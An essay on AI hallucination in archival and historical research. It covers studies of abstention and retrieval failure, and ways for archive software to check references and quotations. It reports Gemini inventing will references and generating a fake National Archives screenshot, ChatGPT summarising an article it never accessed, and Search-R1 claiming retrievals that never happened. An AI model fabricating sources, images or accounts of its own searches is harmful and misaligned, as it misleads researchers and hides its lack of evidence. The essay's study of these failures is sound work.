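Checking an archival reference requires comparing more than its number. In Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors*, the family historian Lyn James describes asking Google's Gemini for the will of a Francis Beaton. Gemini dated it to 1652 and gave her four references in a series at the UK National Archives. All four belonged to other men's wills, including PROB 11/221/421, which is the will of Lazarus Swett. Software that only tested whether the numbers existed would have accepted all four.

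James then asked for an image of the search result. Gemini generated a fake screenshot of the National Archives website, with the wrong logo and the word "Archives" misspelt. When she asked how it had found the record, it replied that it had guessed the numbers and had no connection to the catalogue. It also stated flatly in that reply that the series contains no will for this man. If it couldn't search the catalogue, it had no better basis for this denial than for its original claim.

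Invented contents are harder to catch. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions on law, research, medicine and coding over several turns, citing sources for their factual claims. Outside coding, they checked separately whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. One model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, but wrote that it covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without it. The questions were deliberately hard, and newer models may do better.

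A model can produce a summary of a document it never received. In 2024, the editor Nilay Patel gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles in *The Verge* and asked for a summary. The site blocks ChatGPT's browser, so the model couldn't open the page, but it produced a summary with invented details. Willison argues in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that it should have replied that it had no access.

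OpenAI later tested something similar by removing images from prompts that asked about them. Its o3 model still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These figures come second-hand from *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Claude. An archive can reduce the risk by having its software display how many pages of text reached the model. If a 60-page file yields no text because OCR failed, the software can stop before the model writes anything.

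### Can a model indicate that it has no answer?

Language models can withhold a direct answer, or abstain, for example by replying that they don't know or that the question rests on a mistake. Taken literally, then, the ICRC's notice is wrong to claim that because these systems exist to generate content, "they cannot indicate that no information exists".

A test of abstention has to include answerable questions, or a model that refused everything would get full marks. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from the AbstentionBench test, 44.7% of them unanswerable. The unanswerable prompts included questions with false premises, questions that left out necessary information and questions whose answers nobody knows.

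Another approach is to ask hard factual questions and see what a model does when it fails to answer correctly. For models without search, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) calculates

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The lowest rate is 4%, for versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The small model LFM3-1.7B comes next with 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. A net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, also rewards knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. In November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero on an earlier version of the test, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini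 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so progress has been faster than the scores show.

Search can make language models less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of the drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The average for the other eight fell only slightly, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

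No source could answer those questions, whereas an archive may simply lack the document. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested that case by deleting the relevant articles from a Wikipedia index. Ordinary search software still returns its best-ranked passages, so the model gets no sign that the search failed. They compared this with an instruction in the system prompt to answer "unknown" without evidence, and with a message from the search tool that it had found no reliable results. In a stronger version, the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". These are the percentages of unanswerable questions on which models abstained, averaged over two sets of questions:

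| Model | Ordinary search | Instruction in prompt | Message from search tool | Message with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | – | 1 | 5 |

Some models can report a failed search almost perfectly when the software flags it. The two strongest models rarely reported one, largely because they answered from memory. Opus 5.5 was right on over 40% of the questions without any supporting passage. It couldn't answer questions about unpublished harbour minutes from memory, and the test doesn't show whether it would abstain or invent an answer.

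Search-R1 behaved as Gemini had with James. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning included a finding that it had not retrieved, in one case after four failed searches in a row. This is probably a result of its training. *EchoSpec* (2026) points out that a reward for exact answers gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Training a small model this way reduced how often it declined to answer questions with deleted evidence from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

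The type of search matters too. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) included five questions whose answers weren't in the document being searched. The model answered four of them anyway when it used embedding search, but none when it used plain text search, perhaps because a plain text search returns nothing when there is no match. Five questions are too few to establish a rate.

### Whether the retrieved text can answer the question

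A search tool can only report a failure if the software recognises one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in it. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the true answer. The newspaper sentence "Quay labourers walked out over reduced wages" is highly relevant to both "Why did the quay labourers walk out?" and "Who reduced their wages?", but it is sufficient only for the first. A sufficient text can also be wrong, since the newspaper may have misreported the cause.

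Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels, so they used the model to sort the results of larger tests. Models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the text was insufficient, and retrieval made them less likely to abstain overall. With retrieval, abstention fell from 84.1% to 52% of questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of that fall is desirable, because retrieval supplied many answers. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that the smaller model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text, though the questions with insufficient text may have been harder.

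The leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the text was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and others came from what the model had learned in training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against always refusing in such cases. They combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and refuse only when the two together predict an error. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%. Their method suits general questions, but refusing whenever the text is insufficient is better for an archive, where the historian needs a source she can cite.

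Failure is hard to detect in practice. Chandradevan and colleagues tried a strict model judge that removed irrelevant passages and refused to answer if none were left. With Qwen3-8B, it refused on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. When the retrieved text is insufficient, searching again may be more useful than refusing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that writes a note of what is missing and uses it to plan the next search. If the system still finds nothing, an archive could show the reader that note instead of an answer.

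Archives could also list their missing records. Xie and colleagues found that models declined to answer about 90% or more of unanswerable questions when the only evidence retrieved indicated there was no answer. Such evidence is rare, because people seldom write down what they don't know. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind per question raised the rate at which models declined to answer by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked the documents too low. An archivist could write "No minutes survive for 7–21 August 1911" once, and the software could attach that note to every question about those dates, even if the search ranked it low.

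### Checking references, quotations and claims

Software can look up every reference in the catalogue and print the catalogue's title and date beside the answer. If a claim about Francis Beaton appears next to the title "Will of Lazarus Swett", readers can see the mismatch. A failed lookup is less conclusive because, as the ICRC points out, the citation may be incomplete or the document may be in another institution.

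The software can also match quotations against the cited document. It should ignore line breaks, but OCR errors are harder to handle. An exact match would reject a genuine quotation if OCR had misread "Pascoe" as "Pascoc". Allowing one wrong character in 20 would fix this, but it would also accept "The men will now resume work" as a quotation of "The men will not resume work", which differs by one character in 28. The software should therefore highlight any difference and let the historian compare it with the page image.

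Quotation matching can't test a paraphrase, so the software should show the passage beside the claim, with enough of the surrounding text to show who is speaking. Someone still has to read the passage. In the study by Fan and colleagues, two human annotators spent about ten hours on roughly 120 claims from research papers and agreed on 92.5% of judgements about content. Meeting minutes are easier to read than research papers, but checking claims against them still takes time.

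When a model fills a gap in the records with a story, there may be no citation to check, so the software should mark every sentence without one. It should also log each search that found nothing, including the exact query, the date, the filters and the parts of the collection searched. The search software has to write this log itself because a model's description of its own search isn't evidence that the search took place, as Gemini's account of its method and Search-R1's reported findings show.

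### What an empty search proves

Suppose the historian thinks there is an even chance that the harbour master wrote to the board about the strike and that the letter survives in the record office. Her search finds nothing. If $p$ is the probability she started with and $s$ is the chance that the search would find the letter if it exists, the probability that it exists is now

$$P(\text{exists}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

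If the office has scanned everything and the search finds 85% of what is there, the probability falls from 50% to 13%. If the office has scanned only 40% of its papers, $s$ is 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34, and the probability falls only to 40%. A second search with different words, even one that fails independently of the first, would lower it only to 38%, because neither search can reach an unscanned page. She would do better to ask the archivist which boxes nobody has scanned.

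An empty search is most informative when the historian knows where the record ought to be. Marcyk can't prove that an article doesn't exist, but she can check where she would expect to find it. The historian can do the same if the board's letter book for August 1911 survives with all its pages numbered. If she reads it through and finds no letter from the harbour master, she has good evidence that the clerk never copied one into it. The harbour master may still have sent one, or told the board in person.
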